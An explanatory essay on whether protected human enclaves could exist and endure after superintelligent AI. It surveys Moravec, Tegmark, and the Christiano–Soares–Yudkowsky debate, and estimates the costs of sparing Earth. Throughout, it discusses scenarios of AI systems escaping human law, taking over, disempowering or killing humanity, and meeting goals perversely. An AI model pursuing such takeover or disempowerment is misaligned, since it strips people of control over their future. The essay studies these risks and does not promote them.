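# Protected human enclaves after superintelligence: could a sanctuary be set up, and would it last?

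## What is a human sanctuary, and who would set one up?

A human sanctuary, or enclave, is territory or resources that a much stronger party sets aside so that ordinary humans can go on living under its protection. Roboticists, physicists and others writing about the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed it since the early 1990s as one way people might live on alongside machines far more capable than themselves. They usually compare it to a wildlife reserve, but also to zoos and the Amish.

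The scenario assumes superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Such AI would be better than human scientists at research and human generals at strategy, and it would do physical work by directing robots. Ordinary people now have some leverage over the powerful, who need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers, and any of these people can refuse. Once machines do the same jobs better and more cheaply, refusing no longer gives people leverage.

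Nearly all power then lies with the controllers, meaning whoever directs the superintelligent AI and the economy and weapons it runs. They may be a few people, governments, or AI systems that answer to no human. In this scenario, at least one controller, the protector, cares about ordinary humans and uses part of its power to keep a place safe for them. The other controllers may be indifferent, or they may want the land.

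Whether an AI could be a protector depends on its alignment, the degree to which its goals include human interests. An AI's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark illustrates this with tournaments in "losing chess", where the programs try to lose and are about as clever as those that play to win. A sanctuary is most plausible under a partly aligned AI, because a fully aligned one would have little reason to keep humans to one reserve, and one with no regard for them would have no reason to keep a reserve. If people control the AI, the owner's concern for others matters in a similar way, since an AI may serve its owner perfectly while the owner cares only a little about everyone else.

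The last basic concept is the power difference, the gap between what outsiders could do to the sanctuary and what its residents could do in return. Tegmark illustrates this with elephants. Humans have driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct, and if all governments set out together to kill the remaining elephants, they would quickly succeed. Residents of a sanctuary would be in roughly the same position. They would be exposed to intrusion, in which outsiders enter, seize or use the sanctuary against its terms, and to curtailment, in which its area, resources or freedoms shrink, often lawfully or gradually.

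### Who does the protecting

In one form of sanctuary, the people who own or command the machines run the reserve and set aside land and income for everyone else. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *The Age of Robots* (1993), saw a hint of how this might work in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign labour bought with oil money stands in for total automation and the citizens share in the wealth. Tegmark gives a much grimmer example from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*. There the owners of the robots house unemployable Americans in cramped welfare blocks, feed them, keep them healthy and put contraceptives in the water, so that most of the population dies out and leaves the rich with larger shares. It is doubtful that this counts as a sanctuary, since the residents are safe for only one generation, but human control alone does not rule it out.

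A second possibility is that AI systems nobody controls grant the reserve. Humans would then be unable to set or revise its terms, and the reserve would depend entirely on what the AI happened to value. In Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps a breeding population of humans for much the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. Tegmark notes that people design zoos to please visitors more than pandas, so human life under a zookeeper would probably be less fulfilling than it could be. He adds that an AI's builders could also bring about this outcome by giving it the goal of keeping at least a billion humans safe and happy. The AI might meet that goal by confining them to a "happiness factory" of virtual reality and recreational drugs, and use the rest of Earth for other purposes.

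The third form is a partition, which the parties agree to before the power gap between them has fully opened. Humans get Earth or the solar system, and somebody else gets the rest. The parties might be human factions that disagree about what to do with the universe, or they might be humans and AI systems. A partition differs from the other two forms in its timing, because both sides have a say when they make the agreement but only one has any power when it is tested. A controller, human or artificial, must still guard the boundary afterwards, so a partition in operation becomes one of the other two forms, backed by the earlier agreement.

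### States, bunkers and simulations

A sanctuary would not be a sovereign state in the ordinary sense, even if it had its own flag, parliament and courts. A state can usually inflict heavy losses on an invader or find allies who need it. A reserve under human controllers is more like a village on a private estate, whose residents can at least plead with an owner who thinks roughly as they do. In a reserve granted by an AI, even pleading may not work. A partition most resembles a state because a treaty fixes its border, but the people on the weaker side could not punish a breach of that treaty.

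A sanctuary also differs from a disaster bunker, which uses thick walls, stores and perhaps secrecy to protect a small number of people from a temporary event. A sanctuary's neighbours are permanent, they know where it is, and its residents could not build a wall that would stop them. Human or AI controllers could hide a reserve from rivals, but the residents cannot hide it from the controllers, and a partition works only if everyone knows where the boundary is.

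Some authors count stored brain scans or simulations as a kind of survival, and these would take very few resources. Moravec, in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), estimated that 10^15 bits would encode a human brain, and that a body and its surroundings would take a thousand times more, or 10^18 bits. A city of a million people would then need 10^24 bits. The solar system has about 10^56 atoms, so at one bit per hundred atoms it could hold 10^30 such cities. Moravec thought that powerful future minds would occasionally recall the human past in such detail that the people in it would be as alive there as anywhere. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in the discussion under his online essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, allows that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners.

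A scan of a person is not alive while it is stored. A simulated person may be, but whoever runs the computer can pause, edit or delete that person without crossing any border. In all three forms of sanctuary, by contrast, existing people go on living in their own bodies and have children, on territory that outsiders can respect or violate. A sanctuary can be defined without deciding whether a simulated life is worth as much as a biological one.

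### From Moravec's retirement to Tegmark's zones

Moravec gave the idea its first detailed form. In *The Age of Robots* he expected robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040, and fully automated companies soon after. Voters would tax the companies and pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. The result would be "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Humans would control the companies through laws built into the companies' motives. These would include police clauses that oblige law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws, and antitrust clauses that make overgrown companies split.

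On Moravec's Earth, people may improve their biology within broad human limits, but anyone who wants to go further, for example by becoming a robot, must give up legal standing as a human. They lose the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth, and in return receive a payment large enough to set up a homestead in space. Moravec calls these emigrants "Exes", and uses the same name for the space divisions of companies that have failed on Earth. No voters supervise the Exes. They redesign themselves at will, and their neighbours are likely to consume those that fall behind for their matter and energy. Moravec saw that the Exes could endanger Earth, and suggested that the police clauses might grow into a planetary defence.

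In principle, the residents of this sanctuary also control it, which makes it the most attractive version in the literature and perhaps the least stable. In Moravec's account, the vote is one of the very few advantages humans keep. But he also expects companies competing for customers to build ever more accurate models of human psychology and to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He does not explain what would stop these companies from steering how people vote as well.

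Two years later Moravec was gloomier about the border, or at least more frank. In *Superhumanism* (1995), a *Wired* interview, Charles Platt suggested to him that the system seemed fundamentally unstable. Moravec agreed, and said everything would depend on how people built the machines and the laws that governed them. It might end, he said, after a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised in space, as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competition drives these machines far ahead of the machines on Earth, until they want Earth's material. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that. He expected the takeover to be quick and painless, and took comfort in the thought that the machines would recreate human civilisation as a simulation.

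Tegmark took up the same material in 2017, in a chapter of twelve scenarios, and placed the enclaves on Earth. In his "libertarian utopia" the planet is divided into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. The human-only zones ban technologically enhanced organisms and machines of human-level intelligence or above. They exist because the competing superintelligences have agreed on a single rule, the protection of private property, and because groups of humans decided early on to forbid the sale of property in their zones to non-humans. The machines become vastly richer than the residents, but this does the residents little harm because the two economies are largely separate. In the mixed zones, land is the only human possession the machines want to buy, and most landowners sell a little of it for a guaranteed permanent income.

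He then gives reasons to doubt his own scenario. The balance among the superintelligences may not hold for millennia, because they could merge or the cleverest could take over. It is also unclear why they would respect the property of people they do not need. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has suggested that AI systems will respect humans for having given rise to them. Tegmark replies that humans owe their existence to their DNA but still thwart its goals by using birth control. Even if property rights held, the machines could persuade residents to campaign for legal land sales, and a parent might well sell to save a sick child. Falling birth rates could also empty the zones within a few millennia without any interference. The zones could be lost in either of these ways without an intrusion, which suggests that a sanctuary needs protection against bargains its own residents would freely make.

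In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, by contrast, one AI is in charge of everything. It divides Earth into sectors for different tastes and religions, each with its own local rules, and bans weapons and rival superintelligences in all of them. Residents may move between sectors, and every child learns of this right, but nobody can challenge the AI.

More recent proposals mostly divide space into separate regions. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, consider preserving Earth and its surroundings while transforming the rest of the reachable universe into whatever has the most moral value. They also trace the theme through science fiction, including Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), in which advanced AI systems hold Earth and the inner solar system and humans move outwards. *Sanctuary for Humans*, an online post, proposes reserving Earth or the solar system for humans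 alone, forever. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another online essay, instead considers survival granted by AI systems. It argues that systems with only a slight regard for humanity might spare it because doing so would take very few of their resources, though humans would lose their say over most of the future.

### What a sanctuary needs

These versions differ considerably, but all depend on the same few conditions. One is that the protector can spare the resources to guard the sanctuary and can forgo whatever it would have gained from the land, minerals and sunlight it leaves to humans. Tegmark assumes that an all-powerful AI would give up very little to keep humans in a zoo, which is plausible if the protector has no rivals but less clearly so if it is struggling against them.

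A sanctuary would need few resources, but somebody with enough power still has to want ordinary humans to go on living, and in a way that those humans would accept. The happiness factory fails this test even though its keeper does exactly what its builders asked.

A sanctuary also requires other powerful actors to stay out. Companies with human law built into them protected Moravec's retired Earth, but in his 1995 version it still fell to machines that had escaped that law. One generous controller among several is not enough unless it can hold off the others or reach an agreement with them.

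Finally, the arrangement has to last even if its founders die, lose power or change their minds, and after newer systems replace their AI. Small yearly risks add up. If a sanctuary had a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting 700 years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed.

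## What would it cost to spare a planet for humans?

The simplest way to price a sanctuary is by the sunlight its owner gives up. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc 6,370 km in radius, about 150 million km away. Its share of the Sun's output is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

πr² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) put the light reaching Earth at 5.474 million exajoules a year, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Earth reflects 30% of this and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10^17 watts.

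A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about seven millionths of the sunlight Earth absorbs. People get that energy from food, and crops waste most of the light that falls on them. But even if farms turned only a thousandth of their sunlight into food, they would need less than 1% of what the planet absorbs. World energy demand is 633 exajoules a year, or 2 × 10^13 watts. That is 25 times what human bodies use, but only one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output.

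Guards would also use resources, though probably not many. The researcher Carl Shulman argues in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* that several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little energy compared with the humans' own metabolism.

A controller that wanted most of the Sun's light would surround the Sun with a swarm of collectors, called a Dyson sphere. To spare Earth, it would leave a gap in the swarm that followed the planet around its orbit. It would also have to direct the swarm's waste heat away from Earth, because collectors eventually give off the energy they take in as heat. A shell inside Earth's orbit, complete except for the gap and radiating evenly in all directions, would send Earth about as much power in infrared as the Sun now sends in light, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap.

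### Why a tiny price may go unpaid

Some people take comfort from figures like these. Space is big, they say, so machines with a whole solar system to use will have no need of Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, replied in 2024 with an analogy. The French billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and Earth's share of the Sun's output, applied to that fortune, comes to $77. If you ask Arnault for $77, he will not send it to you. However rich a controller is, leaving a gap for Earth gives it slightly less to spend on everything else it wants, and its wealth is no reason to accept the loss. (Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that humans could buy the sunlight through trade, which is a question about bargaining.)

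The argument assumes that the controller has no wish for humans to live and that it always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky defends the second assumption by pointing out that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even if most AI systems were easily satisfied, one ambitious system could take all the sunlight the others had left.

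Readers made two main objections. The first was that Arnault does give money away. A commenter put the total at about $100 million, a bit under a thousandth of his fortune, so it would have been right to predict that he would spare a little for the less fortunate. The second was that the analogy has too many people asking for money. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost over $600 billion, more than three times what Arnault had, whereas humans are asking for only one Earth. Arnault might well pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

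The second objection is better than the first, but it assumes that humans would be the only candidates for a spare planet. Another reader replied that a superintelligence might see many others, including other species and its own superseded predecessors. Humans did build the superintelligence, which may or may not count in their favor. In any case, Yudkowsky used the analogy only against the argument from size, and it succeeds against that argument.

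People also disagree about how to measure what sparing Earth would require of an AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates in its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that preserving Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. A commenter on the piece objects that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI that cared slightly about Earth might likewise prefer the galaxy.

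Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. He adds that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter accepts this as a description of people but thinks it is a poor description of AI systems trained by trial and reward. Neither has much evidence about how a superintelligence would budget. Sparing Earth would be a tiny sacrifice if it considers the share of its resources given up, but an extremely large one if it considers the absolute amount.

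Another comment in the same discussion shows how much the two measures differ. It assumes that a person needs 100 times their own weight in supporting matter, about eight tonnes, and that an advanced computer could perform 10^35 operations per second with each kilogram. One second of one person's life would then displace about 10^39 operations, which would take all of today's computers three billion years. Yet eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is about one hundred-billionth of Earth's mass.

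### Why the price is highest at the start

Just after a takeover, Earth would have all the factories, mines and power stations, and about half the rocky material in the inner solar system. The controller would not yet have a Dyson sphere, so giving up the whole planet at once would mean giving up almost everything it had. It could instead limit its use of Earth while it built up industry elsewhere, but this would delay its growth.

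Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. A patient AI would lose very little from this delay, because the expansion of the universe takes billions of years to carry distant galaxies out of reach. A year's delay would lose something like one part in billions of what the AI could reach, and a month's delay about a twelfth of that. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He also expects a delay closer to a month than a year.

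Competition makes protecting Earth much riskier. Suppose two equal rivals each have an industry that doubles every month, and one stops growing for a month to protect Earth. It ends the month with half its rival's capacity. The pause barely reduces what the two can eventually gain between them, but it may cause the one that paused to lose a war. Christiano thinks such a conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

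Greenblatt lists racing, impatience and neglect as exceptions to his own estimate. An impatient AI might value this month so highly that waiting would lose it more than a millionth of everything it wanted. A neglectful AI might care slightly about humans but never get round to saving them. People and organisations are similarly bad at carrying out very minor goals that take very few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 20% that something of this sort would stop an AI from acting on a small wish to keep humans alive, though he describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

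Nate Soares adds another early temptation, the energy stored in living things. He says from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning biomass releases about 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon, so the whole biosphere stores around 2.1 × 10^22 joules. Earth absorbs 1.05 × 10^22 joules of sunlight a day, so the biosphere holds about two days of absorbed sunlight, a fifth of what Soares suggests. On land, where nearly all the biomass is, the figure is about seven days, so his number is reasonable there but too high for the planet as a whole.

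The biosphere's energy would matter more to an AI early in its expansion than later. It equals 33 years of present world energy use, which is a lot for an AI that has just taken control of human industry, but a Dyson sphere would collect that much in about 55 microseconds. Even the early AI would have larger sources of fuel, since Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's coal resources at 578,000 exajoules, 27 times the energy in the biosphere. Soares replies to such comparisons that an indifferent AI can take the coal, the Sun and the forests too, as long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect. That is correct for an AI with no regard for humans. For one with even a slight regard for them, as Christiano points out, the gain from burning the biosphere is negligible compared with the loss from delay.

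The same goes for Earth's rock and metal. One commenter under Soares's essay suggests that an AI might take Mercury apart first and leave Earth alone, because Mercury has enough material for a Dyson sphere and Earth has useful infrastructure. Mercury's material would make a shell about a millimetre thick at its current distance from the Sun, which is probably plenty for collectors. Another commenter replies that more material means more space probes and a faster start, so Earth's matter would still be useful even if Mercury supplied enough for the collectors.

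### Heat from the neighbours

Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industry are a much more important and more intuitive threat to humans than a Dyson sphere. For example, almost all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat, which Earth can get rid of only by radiating it into space. Earth has to get warmer to radiate more.

At present the effect is small. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that human energy use heats Earth's surface by an average of 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. But it grows as fast as energy use does. If world energy use starts at 2 × 10^13 watts and grows by 30% a year, it reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 1.2 × 10^15 watts, when it has multiplied sixtyfold:

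ln 60 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 16 years

The 30% annual growth rate is an assumption. At that rate, energy use doubles about every two years and eight months. Nachtrieb and Smith consider a slower case in which AI raises growth in electricity use from 3% to 15% a year.

Balbi and Lingam also give a formula for the warming. If waste heat equals a fraction x of absorbed sunlight, and the average surface temperature starts at 288 kelvin (15°C), then

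warming = 288 × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

The formula has a fourth root because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. At x = 0.01, the warming is 0.7°C. The table applies the formula to the danger points that Balbi and Lingam discuss and shows how long energy use would take to reach each one at three growth rates.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Likely effect | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% | Years at 30% |
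|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | Extra heating close to that from today's added greenhouse gases | 139 | 29 | 16 |
| 9% | 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 212 | 45 | 24 |
| 18% | 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans and many other mammals | 236 | 50 | 27 |
| 72% | 42°C | Earth starts to lose its water | 284 | 60 | 32 |

The formula is crude and can underestimate or overestimate warming. It leaves out atmospheric changes that would add to the warming. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C where the simulations gave between 0.44°C and 0.54°C. But it can also overestimate warming in the short term, because it gives the temperature once Earth has fully adjusted, and the oceans would delay much of the warming by decades. At 30% growth this delay would matter a lot,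 though it would only postpone the damage unless the industry shut down or moved.

Solar power would help only a little. A solar panel warms the planet by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's equations, a perfectly black panel adds heat equal to 30% of the energy it captures. But at 30% growth, this reduction in heat would delay each danger point by less than five years, and the panels would have to cover more and more of the planet. A controller could also put a sunshade in space. Blocking 1% of sunlight would offset the heat in the first row of the table, but offsetting the third row would require blocking 18%, which would reduce the light reaching every farm and forest by the same share.

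So a sanctuary could fail even if every neighbour respected its borders. Tegmark's human-only zones, for example, share an atmosphere with the machine zones, so they could become too hot to live in while the residents still legally owned the land.

The remedy is to move heavy industry off Earth, which a growing economy eventually has to do anyway. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would take about 35 years to equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. The protector's sacrifice is to start moving earlier. Going from 1% of that sunlight to all of it takes about seven doublings of energy use, or 19 years at 30% growth but only seven months if industry doubles every month. The actual delay would be shorter, because the protector's industry could keep growing in space during that time. Greenblatt's estimate of less than a month therefore makes most sense if machines can build more machines very quickly.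 If growth is slower, protection would require a longer delay.

### What a stingy protector might offer instead

A protector might want to save humans without saving Earth. Greenblatt ranks the options by how much of the AI's resources they would use: preserving the planet would use the most, keeping people's bodies alive in shelters would use less, and keeping people only as running computer copies would use the least, perhaps a trillionth. He points out that an AI with only a very small wish to keep humans alive might boil the oceans but still shelter the humans.

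A smaller reserve on Earth would free land and minerals in the early years, when they are most valuable to the protector, and the figures above suggest that a small part of the planet's sunlight could feed everyone. But heat from industry on the rest of the planet would still warm a reserve covering a tenth of the surface. The protector would have to limit that industry, which would lose much of the benefit of a smaller reserve, or put a roof over the reserve and cool it. The cooling machinery would pump heat outside and make the rest of Earth slightly hotter.

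Orbital habitats would avoid this problem because people and industry would no longer share an atmosphere. Even with a generous 1,000 tonnes of structure, soil and radiation shielding per person, habitats for eight billion people would weigh 8 × 10^15 kg, about a billionth of Earth's mass. Lifting the people out of Earth's gravity would take at least 3 × 10^19 joules, about 5% of the energy the world now uses in a year, though rockets would need many times more.

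Timing is again the difficulty, because somebody has to build the habitats before industry ruins Earth, when factories are scarce and rivals may be close behind. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument noted that in an economy that is taking Earth apart, oxygen, food and a protected environment no longer occur naturally, and making them takes a lot of resources. An AI willing to leave people alone on a working planet might not care enough to build them a new one. If it did, the residents would depend on its machinery to breathe, so the habitat would take few resources to guard but would be very easy to switch off.

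Storing people as data or frozen brains would take even fewer resources. On Moravec's estimate of 10^15 bits for a human brain, eight billion brains would need 8 × 10^24 bits. At one bit per hundred atoms, all of them would fit in about 16 kg of carbon. An AI could scan people or freeze their brains, use Earth as it liked, and revive them once doing so would take a negligible share of its resources. Scanning or freezing eight billion people would take time and equipment, but keeping them stored afterward would take almost no resources.

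Storing people for later revival would not provide a sanctuary in the meantime, since nobody would be living in it. Greenblatt counts a computer copy as survival only if the person agrees to it, or would accept it on reflection, and otherwise counts the process as death. Revival would also require the AI to decide a second time to spend resources on humans. It could delay that decision indefinitely, and the people in storage could not object.

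## Why would those with the power choose to protect humans?

A sanctuary would use very little of a controller's wealth, but the controller would still need a reason to provide it. Human controllers have an obvious reason to protect friends and relatives who are ordinary humans, but affection for a few hundred people gives them little reason to protect the other eight billion. Several authors have therefore looked for reasons to protect everyone.

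### Reasons for human controllers

*Sanctuary for Humans* argues that a sanctuary would help people think clearly about what to do with the universe, assuming they have already made AI safe. They could fill it with biological humans much like themselves, or with something stranger, such as digital minds. If a digital life is worth as much as a biological one and takes far fewer resources, the stranger future could be thousands or millions of times better. But people now alive are unlikely to judge this fairly, because it might mean their own replacement, and "it's hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head." The essay therefore proposes promising everyone now alive a permanent home before deciding what to do with the rest of the universe. The promise would use one star system out of the septillion (10^24) that the reachable universe could contain.

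Fear of replacement biases people, so guaranteeing their safety could improve their judgement. This gives a democracy more reason to offer the guarantee than it gives a few controllers. Someone who directs superintelligent AI has little to fear, and guaranteeing everyone else's safety would not improve that person's judgement. The guarantee would help only if ordinary people still had a vote, or if the controllers wanted their honest advice. A government might offer it early on, for example, to win public consent for a more ambitious use of space.

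People would also have to believe the promise. Anyone who suspects that the protector will take Earth back in a thousand years still has a reason to vote against the stranger future. And the argument gives no reason to keep the promise once people have decided what to do with the universe. A protector who set up the sanctuary only to improve that decision could then close it.

Baum and Owe begin with a thought experiment about a genie that can do anything physics allows with the reachable universe but cannot do its own moral reasoning, so humans have to tell it what to value. They then pose what they call the Difficult Question, which is whether humans should be replaced by something superior in every morally relevant way if this meant that all humans would die. One intuition is that they should, because a species has no special worth just for being that species. Another is that human extinction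 would be a terrible loss, and that it is too much to ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they love.

People who want to preserve humanity and people who want to transform the universe into something more valuable could both get nearly everything they want by dividing it. The universe has between 10^11 and 10^12 galaxies, so humans could keep the whole Milky Way and still leave almost everything else for transformation. A controller who sees the appeal of both goals would probably find this attractive. One who cares only about making the universe as valuable as possible would still lose something by sparing Earth, and Baum and Owe admit that they cannot definitively reject this view.

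Baum and Owe also offer a political argument. People may disagree about advanced AI so strongly that they go to war over it, in a world with thousands of nuclear weapons, and a partition acceptable to both sides would make war less likely. Baum and Owe cite research, some of it their own, in which most work on AI ethics put humans first. They take this as a sign that many developers would want humans preserved, and that perhaps all developers could agree to the partition. But wanting to avoid a war is a reason to compromise only with people who can fight one. Rivals could sign a partition for this reason while they are still evenly matched, but once one side had won, it would no longer have this reason to honour the agreement.

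Baum and Owe's argument from uncertainty would still apply to a controller with no rivals. A controller that doubts its own values, or doubts that its machines will carry them out properly, could keep Earth as insurance. Suppose somebody tells an AI to maximise happiness and it fills the universe with smiley faces, which have no value to anyone. If Earth is still there, something good has survived the mistake. However, Baum and Owe note that a faulty AI might not respect Earth's boundary either. Insurance also doesn't require eight billion people, since a few thousand in a well-stocked habitat might be enough, and a controller with no doubts would have no reason to keep Earth as insurance.

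A less dignified motive is that those with the power might enjoy keeping humans, much as Tegmark's zookeeper does. Baum and Owe suggest that anyone who liked having humans as pets might prefer to keep Earth as a kind of wildlife reserve. This protection would last only as long as the owner stayed interested.

Baum and Owe also discuss what should happen if the civilisation that transforms the rest of the universe later finds a better way to do it. That civilisation would then face the Difficult Question about itself. They suggest leaving the first transformed region alone and starting again farther out, which would eventually surround Earth with rings of newer and newer civilisations. A controller that expected to be overtaken might therefore spare humans to establish a custom of sparing one's predecessors. Baum and Owe don't draw this conclusion, and it is a weak basis for protection because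 the newcomers would decide for themselves whether to follow the custom.

### How generous are the powerful now?

All these reasons depend on the controllers being at least slightly generous. Giving by governments and very rich people today is some evidence about this, though the recipients are usually other humans and seldom entirely powerless.

Countries that give foreign aid evidently consider their own security as well as other people's need. The main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The United Nations target is 0.7%, which only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded. Donors spent 13% of the total on refugees inside their own borders. Counting aid from European Union institutions, Ukraine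 received $44.9 billion, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion.

Aid was also unreliable. According to a press release from the OECD (2026), it was 0.34% of national income in 2024, then fell by 23.1% in real terms in a single year, the largest fall on record, even though the donors' economies grew by 1.7%. The United States cut its aid by 57%, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. For a sanctuary, this unreliability is more worrying than the low level of aid, because an aid programme can restart after losing most of its money for a year, but a sanctuary might not survive a year without guards.

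Some of the very rich already own or run companies that build AI, so their record of giving is relevant here. ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026) reproduces Forbes estimates of how much each has given over a lifetime, as a share of present wealth plus past gifts. Google co-founder Larry Page has given 0.03%, and the investor Warren Buffett has given almost 32%. Fortune (2026) reports that MacKenzie Scott, the ex-wife of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, has given 46%. Among the 400 richest Americans, a third had given less than 1% and ten had given at least 20%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 Most Generous American Billionaires* (2024).

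Conservation is a closer parallel in one respect, since wild animals cannot vote or repay a donor. Deutz and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Financing Nature* that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion a year on protecting nature, about 0.15% of world output. They also estimated that governments spent between $274 billion and $542 billion a year on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that harm nature. So a protector can fund a reserve and still spend far more subsidizing activities that damage it.

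The table compares these shares with one millionth, because Paul Christiano has argued that humans would devote more than that to weaker creatures.

| Giver | Share given | Multiple of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | 0.03% of wealth, over a lifetime | 300 |
| Elon Musk | 0.06% of wealth, over a lifetime | 600 |
| Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | 0.11% of wealth, over a lifetime | 1,100 |
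| The world, on conservation | About 0.15% of output, each year | 1,500 |
| Donor countries, on foreign aid | 0.26% of income, in 2025 | 2,600 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | 2.78% of wealth, over a lifetime | 27,800 |
| Warren Buffett | 31.87% of wealth, over a lifetime | 318,700 |
| MacKenzie Scott | 46% of wealth, over a lifetime | 460,000 |

Earth would probably be less than one billionth of what a controller with most of the reachable universe had. The smallest share in the table, 0.03%, is 300,000 times one billionth. If the controller gave that share to good causes and ordinary humans were one of them, it would be more than enough to protect them. Just after a takeover, when Earth is nearly everything the controller has, 0.03% would not be nearly enough.

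Generosity tends to lag behind wealth. In 2025 gifts by individual Americans grew 1.4% after inflation, while the wealth of billionaires grew 16%, according to Fortune (2026). The 25 leading American philanthropists have given $275 billion, which The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers* puts at 14% of their combined wealth, the lowest share since 2021. Still, Randall (2026), in *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*, reports that the amount given by the very rich has risen 43% since 2022. For a sanctuary the amount matters more than the share, because Earth stays the same size as its protector gets richer. A controller that became a million times richer and gave away a thousandth of its former share would still give a thousand times as much as before.

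It would be unwise to choose a protector by asking the candidates how much they care about humanity, because promises are a poor guide to who will give. The Giving Pledge is a public commitment by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth, yet about a quarter of those who signed have known donations of less than $1 million over ten years, according to Fortune (2025). Some of them may give quietly through their own foundations. George Soros never signed, but he has given away an estimated 76% of his fortune, according to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026).

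All these figures may overstate how generous controllers would be. Donors today often get something back, such as a tax deduction, a good reputation or a grateful ally, and a controller who needs nobody would have no use for these. The figures could also understate generosity. A founder whose fortune is mostly company shares may have to give up some control of the company to donate, whereas sparing Earth would not weaken a controller who had no rivals. Which effect is larger is unclear. Stinginess alone seems unlikely to stop a secure human controller from sparing Earth, but the controller might dislike the people on it or prefer other causes.

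### Would an AI care even a trillionth?

An AI has no relatives to protect. In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued online about whether an AI that had taken over would still care enough about humans to spare them. Their discussion remains the most careful treatment of the question, although neither had direct evidence.

Christiano defined kindness as caring about what existing weak creatures want, and measured it by the share of resources someone would spend on satisfying those wants. Admiring cows doesn't count, because a person who cared only about their appearance would happily replace them with better-looking cow-shaped objects. People kill cows, but Christiano thinks they do it for some real benefit and would not do it for an arbitrarily small one. He argued that humanity as a whole would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to what weak creatures want.

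Christiano pointed out that humans are the only very intelligent minds anyone has observed. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as he understood them, were about 90% confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources to humans. He was surprised that they could be so confident that an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans are. Human preferences are varied and messy, and if an AI's are too, some tiny part of them may well concern the weak. Training would put little pressure on the AI to lose that part, since spending a trillionth of its resources on others is hardly a disadvantage.

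Yudkowsky argued that human kindness was the product of many accidents. Human ancestors needed to trade favours, lived beside their allies, used empathy to predict one another, and were not clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom. An AI would not share this history. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes human kindness look less exceptional, because if ten unrelated accidents all made humans kinder, other minds will probably have some of their own. AI systems also learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and their trainers reward them for at least appearing kind.

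Christiano took more seriously the objection that AI training continues to shape a system's motives as it gets smarter. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were fairly stupid, and had little time to revise them once people were clever enough to see when kindness did not benefit them. Christiano thought this difference mattered only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, but he agreed that enough training on tasks where it was a serious disadvantage would eventually eliminate it. Training for war or ruthless commerce could plausibly have that effect.

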